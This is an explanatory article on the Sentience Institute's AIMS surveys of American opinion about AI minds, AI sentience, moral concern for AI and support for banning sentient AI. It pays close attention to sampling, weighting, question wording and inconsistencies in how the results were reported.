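# The AIMS survey: what the US public thinks about AI sentience and AI rights

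## What is the AIMS survey, and how does it measure opinion?

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey measures US adults' views on artificial intelligence, especially AI that might one day feel. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, has run it repeatedly since 2021. Its researchers ask people whether they see minds in AI, what they think a sentient AI would be owed, whether AI seems dangerous, which technologies they would ban and when they expect sentient AI to arrive. Janet Pauketat, Ali Ladak and Jacy Reese Anthis wrote most of the reports. The results describe what the public believes and are not evidence about whether any AI is sentient.

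### The institute and its reasons for starting in 2021

The Sentience Institute has a moral aim as well as a research one. In *Our Perspective*, its staff say they want every sentient being, animal or machine, to be fully inside the "moral circle", the boundary around the beings whose interests a society takes into account. They see legal rights as an important way to achieve this. The institute opened in 2017 to study farmed animals and added artificial sentience in late 2020.

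So the people who write the questions and interpret the answers also hope public opinion will move in a particular direction. They have made their work fairly easy to check. The public dataset, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues), links to the plans they registered before analysing each wave, and to the questionnaires, raw data and code.

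When the team designed the survey, hardly anyone had polled the public about sentient AI. The first of the five goals in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) was to set a baseline for tracking change. The team also wanted to compare concern for AI with concern for animals and the environment, to learn which attitudes and kinds of people are associated with more concern, and to test their own expectations. They thought that if the public opposed AI rights more than they expected, the institute might do better to study where the opposition comes from.

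The first wave of AIMS happened to measure opinion before most people had any reason to think about AI sentience. The team finished collecting answers in December 2021. About seven months later, a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, argued in public that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and needed legal protection, and lost his job over it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) explain that they kept the names of particular systems, such as GPT-3, mostly out of the main questionnaire so that it would still make sense years later.

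### The waves

The main survey had 86 questions in 2021, and the team has repeated it nearly unchanged. The table gives each sample's size and effective size, which is the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision.

| Wave | Fieldwork | Respondents | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main 2021 | November to December 2021 | 1,232 | 942 |
| Main 2023 | April to May 2023 | 1,169 | 1,109 |
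| Supplement 2023 | May to July 2023 | 1,099 | 1,082 |
| Main 2024 | November to December 2024 | 1,099 | 1,023 |
| Main 2024, Prolific comparison | November to December 2024 | 1,510 | 1,269 |

Anthis and colleagues recruited new respondents for each wave and turned away anyone who had taken part before. They call the study longitudinal, but it compares one cross-section of the country with a later one, so it cannot show whether any individual changed their mind.

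*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) reports a single change of wording between 2021 and 2023, in the question about how many years away sentient AI is. In 2021, respondents typed 0 for "never" and −1 for "it has already happened". The 2023 survey swapped the two codes.

The 2023 supplement is a different questionnaire of 111 questions (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). It mainly covers AI risk, regulation and large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. It also repeats several statements from the main survey without the word "sentient", so that readers can see how much that word affects the answers.

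In 2024 the researchers also gave the main survey to a second group, recruited through Prolific, a platform that many academics use to find participants. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports noticeably different answers from the two groups. For 2024, the series uses the answers from the other group, which had 1,099 people.

Pauketat (2026) wrote in *2025 End of Year Summary* that the institute ran another wave in 2025, along with a new supplement. As of early December 2026, the institute does not appear to have published results from either, so the newest AIMS figures are about two years old.

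### Finding and weighting the respondents

The team recruits through Ipsos iSay, Dynata, Disqo and other opt-in panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to take online surveys. It uses census estimates to set quotas for age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and income. In 2021, some income and education quotas were hard to fill, so the Sentience Institute kept recruiting past its planned stopping point.

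The questionnaire has an attention check midway through. In the 2023 supplement, this was a statement about the history of robots that ended, "If you read this, respond with 'Agree' for this item." Anyone who gave another answer left the survey, and the researchers dropped their data. The check removes most people who click at random, but not those who click "Agree" for every item.

Quotas never match the population exactly, so the researchers then weight the answers by a procedure called raking. In the 2021 sample, women made up 54% of respondents and 52% of the adult population, so each woman counts as slightly less than one person (52/54, or 0.96) and each man as slightly more. People with postgraduate education made up 16% of the sample and 13% of the population, so raking multiplies their weights by 13/16. This second adjustment slightly upsets the balance of men and women, so the program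 keeps adjusting the weights for each trait in turn until all the traits match the census at once.

Weighting makes some answers count for more than others, which reduces the information a sample provides. Statisticians measure this loss as a design effect and divide the sample size by it to get an effective sample size. For 2021, Pauketat and colleagues give a design effect of 1.308, which reduces the sample of 1,232 to the 942 in the table. The later waves matched the census better before weighting and lost much less.

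The papers quote a margin of error of ±3 percentage points, which comes from the standard formula for a proportion. If a share *p* of the population holds some view and a researcher draws *n* people at random, the share in the sample will land within 1.96 standard errors of *p* in 95% of such draws, and the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. This is largest when opinion splits evenly. For 1,100 people:

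$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1100}} \approx 0.030$$

With the effective sample of 942, the margin of error for 2021 is about 3.2 points. The margin for a change between the 2021 and 2023 main waves is roughly 4.3 points on an evenly split question, because both samples contribute error, so a three-point change on a single item could easily be noise.

All of this assumes random sampling, but AIMS surveys people who chose to join a panel. If they think differently about AI from other people of the same age, income and education, raking will not correct the resulting bias and the ±3 margin of error will not account for it.

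### What respondents see

The survey gives respondents short definitions at the start and again on each page where a term appears. It defines sentience as the ability to have good and bad experiences, such as happiness and suffering. Its definition of "robots/AIs" is much broader than everyday usage and covers any intelligent entity built by humans, with or without a body, now or in the future. The examples include robots, problem-solving programs and "virtual copies of human brains". Two people who agree that sentient robots/AIs deserve respect may therefore be thinking of very different things, one of a chatbot and the other of a digitised human being.

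The researchers did not define other terms, including "moral circle" and "welfare", partly to limit how much respondents had to read. In the supplement, they also left "artificial general intelligence", "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" undefined because they wanted answers based on what people already understood the terms to mean.

In 2021 the questions on moral treatment and on AI's place in society came first, in random order. Forecasts followed, then questions about animals and the environment, then psychological tendencies and personal details. The format varies with the subject:

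- For most statements about treatment, policy and threat, respondents choose among six answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". There is no neutral middle, but a separate "no opinion" option follows the six.
- For the mental capacities of current AI, they move a slider from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much").
- For moral concern about eleven particular kinds of AI, the slider runs from 1 to 5.
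- Whether sentient AI exists already, or ever could, is a choice of "yes", "no" and "not sure".
- For timelines, they type in a number of years, and the researchers report the median.

### How answers become percentages and scores

The percentage that "agree" in an AIMS report is the share of respondents who chose "somewhat agree", "agree" or "strongly agree", excluding those who chose "no opinion". In 2023, the published figure for "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs" was 37.7%. If 30% of respondents had no opinion, for example, that would mean 37.7% of the remaining 70% agreed, or about 26% of all respondents.

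In the 2021 wave, an average of 18.3% chose "no opinion" on the nine statements about policies and activism for AI, including legal rights. If the same share had no opinion on the legal rights question in 2023, about 31% of all adults supported legal rights for AI. At that rate, a published figure has to pass 61% to represent a majority of all adults rather than just those with an opinion. On six questions about bans and regulation that Anthis and colleagues report for 2023, between 9% and 13% had no opinion, so the correction is smaller.

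In 2021, about 17% of respondents had no opinion on how sentient AI should be treated, and 11% had none on whether AI is a threat. For comparable statements, the share was 4% on animals and 5% on the environment. Many respondents were apparently considering the AI questions for the first time.

Unlike the "agree" percentages, the percentages for the "yes, no, not sure" questions include undecided respondents. A "yes" figure is therefore a share of all respondents, and this alone makes it look lower than an "agree" figure.

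The team also combines related questions into indices. An average over several answers is steadier than any one of them, because quirks of wording partly cancel out. These are the main ones, with "AS" standing for artificial sentience:

| Index | Questions | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Mind Perception | 4 | Emotions, feelings, analytical thinking and rationality in current AI |
| AI Moral Concern | 11 | Concern for particular kinds of AI, from digital copies of brains to video game characters |
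| AS Treatment | 6 | Respect, the moral circle, torture, damage, reprogramming, importance of AI welfare |
| Malevolence Protection | 3 | Sadism, vindictive punishment, and blackmail by threats to an AI |
| Pro-AS Activism | 9 | Legal rights, welfare standards, research safeguards, willingness to demonstrate |
| AS Caution | 3 | Global bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids |
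| Perceived Threat | 3 | Harm to oneself, to people in the USA and to future generations |

The names can be misleading. Only one of the three questions in AS Caution is about sentience, and a person could score high on the measure because they are uneasy about altering human beings.

For the indices that use agreement statements, the researchers handle "no opinion" differently. They recode the answers from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree") and place "no opinion" at 4, the midpoint. Someone who agrees with one statement (6), somewhat agrees with another (5) and has no opinion on a third (4) scores 5. Pauketat and colleagues argue that leaving out people with no opinion would shrink the sample, and could bias it if those people differ systematically from everyone else. That seems reasonable, but placing them at the midpoint treats having no opinion as being exactly halfway between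 agreeing and disagreeing. It also means that an index can rise between waves just because people who once had no opinion have formed one, even if the balance among those with opinions does not change.

### Predictions made in advance

The published papers often describe levels of concern or mind perception as "surprisingly high", meaning higher than the researchers predicted before they saw the data. As part of the 2021 preregistration, four of the researchers gave 80% credible intervals (ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true result) for 82 of the 86 questions. They predicted that 7% to 20% of respondents would agree that the welfare of robots/AIs is among today's most important social issues, but 30.3% agreed.

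Anthis and colleagues say that about 80% of the prediction intervals contained the survey result, as they should. The Sentience Institute had earlier given a lower count, with 53 of 77 results (69%) inside the range. Of the 24 misses, the researchers had guessed too low on 18 and too high on 6. They seem to have been mildly overconfident, with a real tendency to underestimate the public.

In a footnote to the 2021 report, Pauketat and colleagues explain that two of the four researchers had understood "agreement" to exclude "somewhat agree", and that the report shows only the other two's predictions. For those statements, "surprisingly high" therefore means higher than two members of the institute's team expected.

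In March 2022, before sharing the results, the survey team asked users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, to predict the results for five of the questions. The forecasters underestimated public support for banning the development of sentient AI and for its legal rights, as well as how important people consider AI welfare and how much of a threat they think AI poses to future generations. They overestimated only the share of people who believe that AI could ever be sentient.

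## Do Americans think AI has a mind, and when do they expect it to be sentient?

On average, Americans credit today's AI with a good deal of reasoning and much less feeling. The main survey asks people to rate four capacities of current robots/AIs on a slider from 0 to 100. Anthis and colleagues report these averages:

| Capacity of current AI | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 62.7 | 67.1 |
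| Being rational | 51.4 | 53.8 |
| Experiencing emotions | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| Having feelings | 33.7 | 36.5 |

All four averages were higher after the release of ChatGPT. The average for analytical thinking rose most, though the institute's publications differ on which changes between the waves are statistically significant.

The scores for emotions and feelings are hard to interpret. Someone who sets the slider at 35 might mean that AI has faint emotions, that there is about a one-in-three chance it has any, or that they don't know. An average in the mid-thirties could also come from a majority near zero and a minority near the top. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, instead tested Americans' knowledge of what AI can and cannot do. Many answered that AI cannot experience genuine emotions, which the institute counted as correct.

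The 2023 supplement asked about the same four capacities in large language models, with ChatGPT as the example, and these models scored lower than "robots/AIs". People may see less mind in chatbots than in whatever else they picture when they read "robots/AIs". But a different group of people answered the supplement, and most of its questions were about risk and regulation, so these differences may explain part of the gap.

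### Three kinds of capacity

The supplement added ten more capacities for language models, from self-awareness to seeking power. Pauketat and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, which groups questions based only on whether the same people tend to rate them high or low together. A capacity can therefore belong firmly to a group even if most people think language models lack it.

Three groups fitted the answers well:

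- **Cognitive and relational:** thinking analytically, being rational, situational awareness, self-control, understanding and upholding human values, keeping to human-safe goals, and being friendly with humans.
- **Self-direction:** seeking power, having their own motivations and deciding their own goals.
- **Affective and experiential:** having feelings and experiencing emotions.

The self-awareness question tracks the first two groups about equally. Its loading, which measures how closely a question tracks a group, was 0.39 on the first and 0.38 on the second. A model with a single group, "mind", fitted badly, with an error score of 0.174. The model with three groups scored 0.060, and 0.08 or less counts as good.

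Surprisingly, friendliness had a loading of 0.85 on the cognitive group and only 0.02 on the affective one, so people who rated a chatbot as friendly were not especially likely to think it felt anything. Pauketat and colleagues worry that people could go on denying feelings to sociable machines and use that denial to exclude them from moral concern. Another possible explanation is that the groups partly reflect what people want and fear from chatbots, as well as beliefs about minds. Nearly everything in the cognitive group is something people want from a chatbot, while power-seeking and private motives are things they fear.

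### Is any AI sentient already?

A slider lets people say that AI has a little feeling without having to answer yes or no. AIMS also asks directly whether any robots/AIs that currently exist are sentient. In 2023, 18.8% said yes, 42.2% said no and 39.0% were not sure. In 2024, the unweighted figures were 17%, 45% and 38%, according to Pauketat and colleagues.

The share answering "yes" has barely changed. Without weighting, it was 16% in 2021, 18% in 2023 and 17% in 2024, and differences that small could easily be noise. Over the same period, ChatGPT made talking to a machine an everyday experience for many people. If using chatbots persuades people that AI is sentient, the effect was too small to show up in these figures, or an opposite effect cancelled it out.

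The question covers any AI anywhere, so someone who answers "yes" need not be thinking of a chatbot. Some respondents may have in mind a humanoid robot they saw in a video, or an AI they suspect a company is hiding.

In 2023, 25.6% of the youngest age group thought sentient AI already existed, compared with 10.7% of people aged 55 and over. Some of this gap may come from bogus answers, which are a particular problem among young members of opt-in panels.

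### Three answers about the future

In 2023 the main survey asked about future sentience in three ways, and each result on its own would support a different headline.

- Could it ever be possible for robots/AIs to be sentient? 38.2% said yes.
- How likely is it that they will be sentient within the next 100 years? The average answer was 64.1%.
- "If you had to guess", in how many years will they be sentient? The median answer was five.

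So most people would not say that sentient AI is possible, yet the typical guess put its arrival at about 2028. The first question offers "not sure" as an answer. In 2024, 40% chose it, 35% said yes and 25% said no, before weighting. The second question has no such option, so undecided people have to pick a point on the scale, and many presumably pick one around the middle or above. The 64.1% is the average of people's estimates, not the share of Americans who expect sentient AI.

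The third question is the most leading. Respondents estimate how many years away sentient AI is, which implies that it is coming. Those who disagree have to type a special code, and only 10.0% did so in 2023. Many of the people who would not say that AI could ever be sentient must therefore have given a date or said that sentient AI already exists. Pauketat and colleagues noticed the same pattern in the 2021 data and warned that answers about AI sentience depend on how a survey frames the question.

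The five-year median also leaves out the people who answered "never". It counts the 20.0% of respondents who said that sentient AI already exists as zero years. They make up about 22% of the people in the calculation, so only another 28% or so had to guess between one and five years to bring the median down to five. Many of the people who gave a date may be very unsure of it.

Respondents to the supplement also estimated when three other kinds of AI would arrive. Again excluding "never" answers, the median was two years for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), and five each for human-level AI and artificial superintelligence. Researchers generally use "AGI" for a system that can match people across most mental tasks, so it is odd to expect it three years before human-level AI, and odder to expect superintelligence no later than human-level AI. The terms were not defined, so many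 respondents were probably reacting to how they sounded, and some may have taken "AGI" to mean something close to the chatbots they already knew.

### Did the expected date really move closer?

The institute's publications conflict on how the timeline for sentient AI changed. In the 2023 report, Pauketat and colleagues give a median of ten years for 2021 and five for 2023. They describe this as a three-year decrease and say it is not statistically significant. In the introduction to a later conference paper, Anthis and colleagues give five years as the 2021 median. In the results section, they call the change between the waves significant but urge caution because the wording had changed.

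These statements can't all be right. Falling from ten years to five is a drop of five years, and if the median was already five in 2021, it did not fall.

Because the wording changed, a typed 0 meant "never" in 2021 and "already" in 2023. The researchers allowed for this when they prepared the data, and their correction works if everyone followed the instructions. But the question asks for a number of years from now, so 0 is the natural answer for someone who thinks sentient AI is already here. In 2021, anyone who typed 0 for that reason was counted as believing that AI will never be sentient, and so was left out of the median.

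Suppose seven people answer 0, 0, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, whichever version of the survey they see. Under the 2021 coding, the zeros mean "never" and are dropped, so the median of the remaining five answers is 10. Under the 2023 coding, the zeros mean "already" and are kept, so the median falls to 5 even though the answers are the same.

The numbers in this example are made up, so they show only that the coding could produce a drop of this size.

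The 2023 figure looks like the more reliable of the two. The 20.0% who typed the code for "already" are close to the 18.8% who said in a separate question that sentient AI exists. If many people had typed 0 in 2023 to mean "never", the first share should have been well above the second, although the totals could match even if different people gave the two answers. The raw data are public, so anyone could check the 2021 wave for the error by counting the respondents who said that sentient AI already existed and then typed 0 for the number of years. Until someone does, it is better to treat five years as a rough estimate for 2023 than as the endpoint of a trend.

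### What people expect a world with sentient AI to be like

AIMS respondents also imagine a future in which sentient AI is widespread and rate six statements about it from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) combines the answers of the 2,401 people in the 2021 and 2023 waves.

| In this future world, to what extent… | Average (1 to 5) |
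|---|---|
| are AIs used as subjects in scientific and medical research? | 3.43 |
| are AIs exploited for their labour? | 3.25 |
| is it important to reduce the percentage of unhappy sentient AIs? | 3.05 |
| is the welfare of AIs an important social issue? | 2.94 |
| is advocacy for AI rights necessary? | 2.93 |
| are AIs treated cruelly? | 2.79 |

People expect sentient AI to be used more than they expect it to be abused. However, the averages are all fairly near the middle of the scale, and individual answers varied widely. Two of the questions also involve value judgments as well as forecasts. For example, someone who rates advocacy as unnecessary may expect AIs to be treated well, or may think they don't deserve advocates.

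Pauketat and colleagues then tested which traits went with higher ratings, holding the others constant. Seeing more mind in current AI, tending to attribute human qualities to machines, and being politically liberal each went with higher ratings on all six statements. People who believe that artificial beings can have spirits gave higher ratings on every statement except the one about research use. Older people expected more exploitation, more use in research, and a greater need for advocacy. People who felt threatened by AI expected more cruelty but saw less need for advocacy.

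People who gave high ratings to the bad outcomes tended to give high ratings to the good ones too. Those who expected more cruelty also tended to expect AI welfare to matter more as a social issue (a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match). One possible explanation is that people who take AI minds seriously expect both mistreatment and a movement against it. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that seeing minds in AI encourages people to think about what AI might experience. But the ratings of mind, human-like qualities and the future all came from sliders, and some people may drag sliders further to the right than others, which would by itself produce some of these correlations.

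None of the six forecasts changed significantly between 2021 and 2023, despite the release of ChatGPT. The survey gave respondents no further details about the world they were asked to imagine, so some may have pictured androids with feelings and others office software.

### What other surveys find

The closest comparison is *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), for which Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal, in May 2024. They asked about "subjective experience", which they defined as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including both perceiving and feeling. This is broader than sentience in AIMS, because a machine that saw colours but never felt good or bad would qualify.

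They asked for probabilities instead of a yes or no. The median answers were:

| Chance that AI… | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| has subjective experience now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| will have it by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| will have it by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| will never have it | 10% | 25% |

The public's median estimate of 5% for the present can be consistent with the 17% to 19% in AIMS who say that sentient AI exists, because the median is the probability given by the middle respondent, while the AIMS figure is a share of people. Both results would follow if about a fifth of the public were fairly confident that sentient AI exists and nearly everyone else put the chance close to zero. The public's mean probability was 16%, about three times the median, which suggests that a minority did give high numbers.

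Timelines differ much more. Dreksler and colleagues asked some respondents to name the year by which AI would be 50% likely to have subjective experience, and the median for both the public and the researchers was 2050. That is 26 years after the survey, compared with five years in AIMS. The definition can't easily explain the gap, since subjective experience is the broader concept and AI should meet it sooner. The sample may explain part of the gap, because Dreksler and colleagues recruited the public through Prolific, and in the 2024 AIMS comparison only 11% of Prolific users said that sentient AI exists, compared with 17% of the main sample. But much of the difference probably comes from asking for a considered probability instead of a single guess.

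Even within the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, answers depended on the question format. People who had to name a year for each probability gave a median of 2075 for a 90% chance. People who had to give a probability for each year put the chance at only 60% by 2100. The researchers warn that the first group's dates may be too early because people in it could not answer "never". The two formats did not produce significantly different answers for the year when the chance passes 50%.

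Few 2026 polls appear to ask Americans specifically about AI sentience. Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,000 US adults agreed that "non-human entities (e.g., animals, nature, or robots)" experience feelings. Anyone who believes that dogs have feelings could agree, so the result tells us almost nothing about how many people think robots have them.

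Dreksler and colleagues also found that most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Among the AI researchers, there was no task on the list for which a majority said this. Some people already use chatbots as therapists. If the public continues to think such work requires subjective experience, more people may come to believe that the AI doing it can feel. They could instead decide that the work never required feeling.

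## Why do many people want sentient AI both protected and banned?

In the 2023 main survey, 71.1% of people with an opinion agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, and 61.5% supported a global ban on developing it, so many must have agreed with both statements. AIMS had no question about their reasons. They may want to spare AI from suffering, fear AI, or not have thought about it much.

### What people would grant a sentient AI

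Anthis and colleagues report these levels of agreement for 2023:

| Statement about sentient AI | Agree |
|---|---|
| It deserves respect | 71.1% |
| Research practices should have safeguards that protect its well-being | 65.2% |
| Welfare standards should protect its well-being | 57.5% |
| The world should ban using it for labour without its consent | 47.9% |
| It deserves to be in the moral circle | 44.6% |
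| It should have legal rights | 37.7% |

Respecting AI requires nothing specific of a respondent, and research safeguards apply only to scientists. Fewer people support legal rights or a labour ban, which could limit what everyone else does with AI. The moral circle doesn't fit this pattern, because including AI in it also requires nothing specific, yet support is lower. However, the survey did not define the term, and some people may have rejected it because they didn't recognise it.

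In the 2023 supplement, 39.4% supported a "bill of rights" for sentient AI, about the same share as supported legal rights. The Sentience Institute reports that 68% agreed that if a large language model became able to suffer, people must not cause it unnecessary suffering. According to Pauketat and colleagues, about half agreed that in that case "we must respect their personhood". That is more than supported legal rights, perhaps because respecting personhood doesn't require changing any law.

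Of the eleven kinds of AI in the survey's moral concern questions, exact digital copies of human brains received the most concern and video game characters the least. In 2023, Pauketat and colleagues found no significant difference between exact digital copies of animals and human-like retail robots. This is odd if people are judging by the capacity to feel, because an exact copy of a dog would presumably feel whatever a dog feels, while a retail robot might feel nothing. Looking human seems to matter too. Overall, the kind of AI accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

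The gap between AI and other non-humans is much larger. Respondents rated sentient AI, animals and the environment on whether each belongs in the moral circle and whether its welfare is among today's most important social issues. AI came last on both. Differences between the three explained about 25% of the variation in ratings on the first statement and 29% on the second. But in 2021 Pauketat and colleagues found that people who gave more consideration to animals or the environment tended to give more to AI too, so concern for one does not seem to come at the expense of the others.

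### How much the word "sentient" matters

The supplement leaves the word "sentient" out of several of these statements. With the word, 65.1% agreed that physically damaging AI without its consent is wrong, compared with 46.2% without it. Support for welfare standards was 57.5% with the word and 43% without it.

The word "sentient" made almost no difference to support for campaigns against the exploitation of AI, which was a little over half either way. "Exploitation" may already suggest a victim who can be wronged. Some people may also have taken it to mean misusing AI to harm others, in which case it wouldn't matter whether the AI could feel.

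The 46.2% is high for a category that includes factory robots and problem-solving programs. Some of these people may object to vandalism, since robots are usually someone's property.

The two wordings appeared in separate surveys with different respondents, and the supplement asked its moral questions after many about risk and safety. The 19-point gap on physical damage is too large to be sampling noise, but the surrounding questions could have caused part of it. A survey that randomly assigned each person one of the two wordings and kept everything else the same would isolate the effect of the wording.

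### Fear of AI and the wish to slow it down

The share of respondents who agreed that AI may harm future generations rose from 69.2% in 2021 to 74.7% in 2023, and the overall perceived threat index also rose significantly. People worry less about themselves than about others. On the supplement's seven-point scale, the average was 4.39 for personal harm, 4.94 for harm to people in the USA and 5.07 for harm to future generations.

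In the supplement, 47.9% of those with an opinion agreed at least somewhat that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". The average answer was 3.86, slightly on the "disagree" side of the midpoint of 4.

Support for restrictions was broader. Of those surveyed, 71.0% supported government regulation that slows AI development, 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans, and 63% supported a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans.

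Polls from 2026 suggest that Americans still want AI regulated. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in June and July that 68% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans holding this view. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a March Quinnipiac poll in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. These polls are about AI in general, so they can't update the AIMS figures on sentient AI.

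### Support for banning sentient AI

The statement "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs" has appeared with the same wording in every AIMS survey:

| Survey | Support for the ban |
|---|---|
| Main 2021 | 57.7% |
| Main 2023 | 61.5% |
| Supplement 2023 | 69.5% |
| Main 2024 | 66% |

In the main surveys, support rose by about eight points over three years. With around 15% of people having no opinion, the margin of error for that change is between four and five points, so the rise is probably real. The change from 2021 to 2023 alone was not statistically significant. The widely quoted figure of 69% comes from the supplement, and comparing it with the 57.7% from 2021 makes support seem to have risen twelve points in under two years.

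The two 2023 surveys took place only weeks apart, and the eight-point gap in support for a ban is unlikely to be due to chance. In the main survey, the ban appeared among statements about protecting sentient AI, while the supplement was mainly about risk. People may have supported a ban more after thinking about danger, or less after thinking about AI welfare.

### How many people hold both views?

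If 61.5% support the ban and 71.1% believe sentient AI deserves respect, the two groups must overlap, because together they come to more than 100%:

$$61.5 + 71.1 - 100 = 32.6$$

So at least about a third and at most 61.5% hold both views. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 44% would hold both (0.615 × 0.711). The actual share may be close to that, because in 2021 Pauketat and colleagues found no correlation between the AS Caution index, which includes the ban, and moral consideration of sentient AI.

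This calculation assumes that the same people had opinions on both the ban and respect. If the 2021 "no opinion" rates (about 15% for caution and 17% for treatment) also applied in 2023, the 2023 figures would be 52% and 59% of all respondents. If everyone had an opinion on at least one question, the overlap could be as small as 11%. The two "no opinion" groups are unlikely to be completely separate, and the exact overlap could be calculated from the public data.

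People can hold both views without contradicting themselves, just as someone can support strong laws to protect dogs and still want to ban breeding dogs that will struggle to breathe.

### Preventing suffering by not creating sentient AI

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger defends both views with a single argument in *Artificial Suffering* (2021). He wants a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness, which he calls "synthetic phenomenology", or knowingly risks creating it. Pauketat and colleagues say his proposal partly inspired the AS Caution index.

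Metzinger starts from the principle that any being able to suffer deserves moral consideration, whatever it is made of. Conscious machines might one day far outnumber humans, so a few million researchers and policymakers now could be responsible for an enormous amount of suffering. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or of what suffering would be in a machine, so nobody can calculate the risk. The harm might also be impossible to undo. Metzinger concludes that taking the risk is wrong until people understand consciousness and suffering much better.

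He pairs the ban with a duty to do research that could shorten or extend it. For example, he proposes four conditions that any system must meet to suffer. Two of them are that it must be conscious and that it must have a model of itself that lets it experience the suffering as its own. If engineers could reliably block any one of the four, the system could not suffer. He admits that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might produce the first case of it.

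*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that his case rests on a category error and is unsound as he formulated it.

The AIMS statement has no end date and gives no reason, so people can agree with it without agreeing with Metzinger. Two other results suggest that concern about AI suffering is not the main motive for most supporters. More people would ban creating sentient AI (61.5%) than would ban making it work without its consent (47.9%), although the idea of a machine giving consent may have puzzled some respondents. In the supplement, slightly more people wanted to ban AI-enhanced humans (71%) and robot-human hybrids (72%) than sentient AI. A wish to spare machines from suffering doesn't easily explain support for a ban on enhanced humans.

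### Fear as the motive

Fear fits those results better. The Sentience Institute suggests that people may be guarding qualities they see as distinctively human, such as sentience, or may prefer things to stay as they are.

The most detailed evidence on fear comes from Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. They used the supplement to study which attitudes go with support for slowing AI down and for banning advanced AI. The ban score averages three answers, about sentient AI, smarter-than-human AI and large data centres. They then added possible predictors in three steps and checked how much of the variation in support each step explained:

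| Predictors included | Slowing AI | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, politics and exposure to AI | 8% | 6% |
| The above, plus trust in government, AI companies and AI | 28% | 20% |
| The above, plus perceived risk | 46% | 46% |

Perceived risk, which combined the extinction statement with the three about harm, was by far the strongest predictor. With the other predictors held equal, people who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on support for bans and 0.49 higher on support for slowing AI. No other predictor in the full model had a coefficient above 0.2.

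People who trusted AI itself were less supportive of both slowing AI and banning it. People who trusted AI companies were also less supportive of slowing AI, but their trust was not significantly related to support for bans after controlling for perceived risk.

Bullock and colleagues also conclude that people who trust the government favour regulation, but this holds only when comparing people with equal trust in companies and in AI. Without that adjustment, their index of trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05) or for bans (−0.01). People who trust the government also tend to trust companies and AI, which is associated with less support for regulation, so the two effects roughly cancel out.

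The results make fear a likely reason for much of the support for bans, but they can't prove it. Respondents answered all the questions in one sitting, so someone who had just agreed that AI is dangerous may have supported a ban to sound consistent. Because support for the three bans was combined into one score, the results also can't show whether fear predicts support for banning sentient AI as strongly as it predicts support for the other two. And some people may both fear AI and worry about its suffering.

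### Opinions that people formed on the spot

Someone new to the subject could agree with both statements without comparing them, because "respect" sounds good and "sentience in robots" sounds alarming. Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, would inflate support for both protection and a ban.

The supplement gives some reason to suspect this. When asked to choose a description of the pace of AI development, 49% said it was too fast, 30% said it was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 19% were not sure. Leaving out the unsure, about 60% thought it was too fast, yet 71.0% agreed with regulation to slow it down. Some of the difference may come from people who are happy with today's pace but want a way to slow development later. Others may find it easier to agree with a statement than to choose among several answers, and more than a third also agreed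 with a reversed statement opposing such regulation.

A tendency to agree with every statement can't be the whole explanation. Only 37.7% supported legal rights, so people were clearly telling some proposals apart. A follow-up question asking supporters of the ban why they want it would distinguish these motives better than repeating the same statements.

### Does fear of AI reduce concern for it?

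The AIMS researchers suspect that more attention to the dangers of AI makes people less willing to consider its interests. If so, campaigns for AI safety could make it harder to protect sentient AI later.

The 2021 evidence for this is weak. Caution was unrelated to moral consideration of sentient AI. More cautious people did expect AI welfare to be a less important social issue in a future full of sentient AI, and they saw less need for advocacy in that future. But people can care about AI welfare and still predict that society will pay little attention to it.

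Pauketat and colleagues found stronger evidence in the supplement, where attitudes formed two clusters. One included caution, perceived threat and belief in existential risk. The other included seeing minds in language models, concern for how people treat AI, trust in AI and positive feelings towards it. People who scored high on one cluster tended to score low on the other, and supporters of a bill of rights were more often in the second. Believing that AI should be subservient to humans was not clearly associated with either cluster.

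In their report, the researchers say that each wave links more caution to less moral consideration, which overstates the 2021 result.

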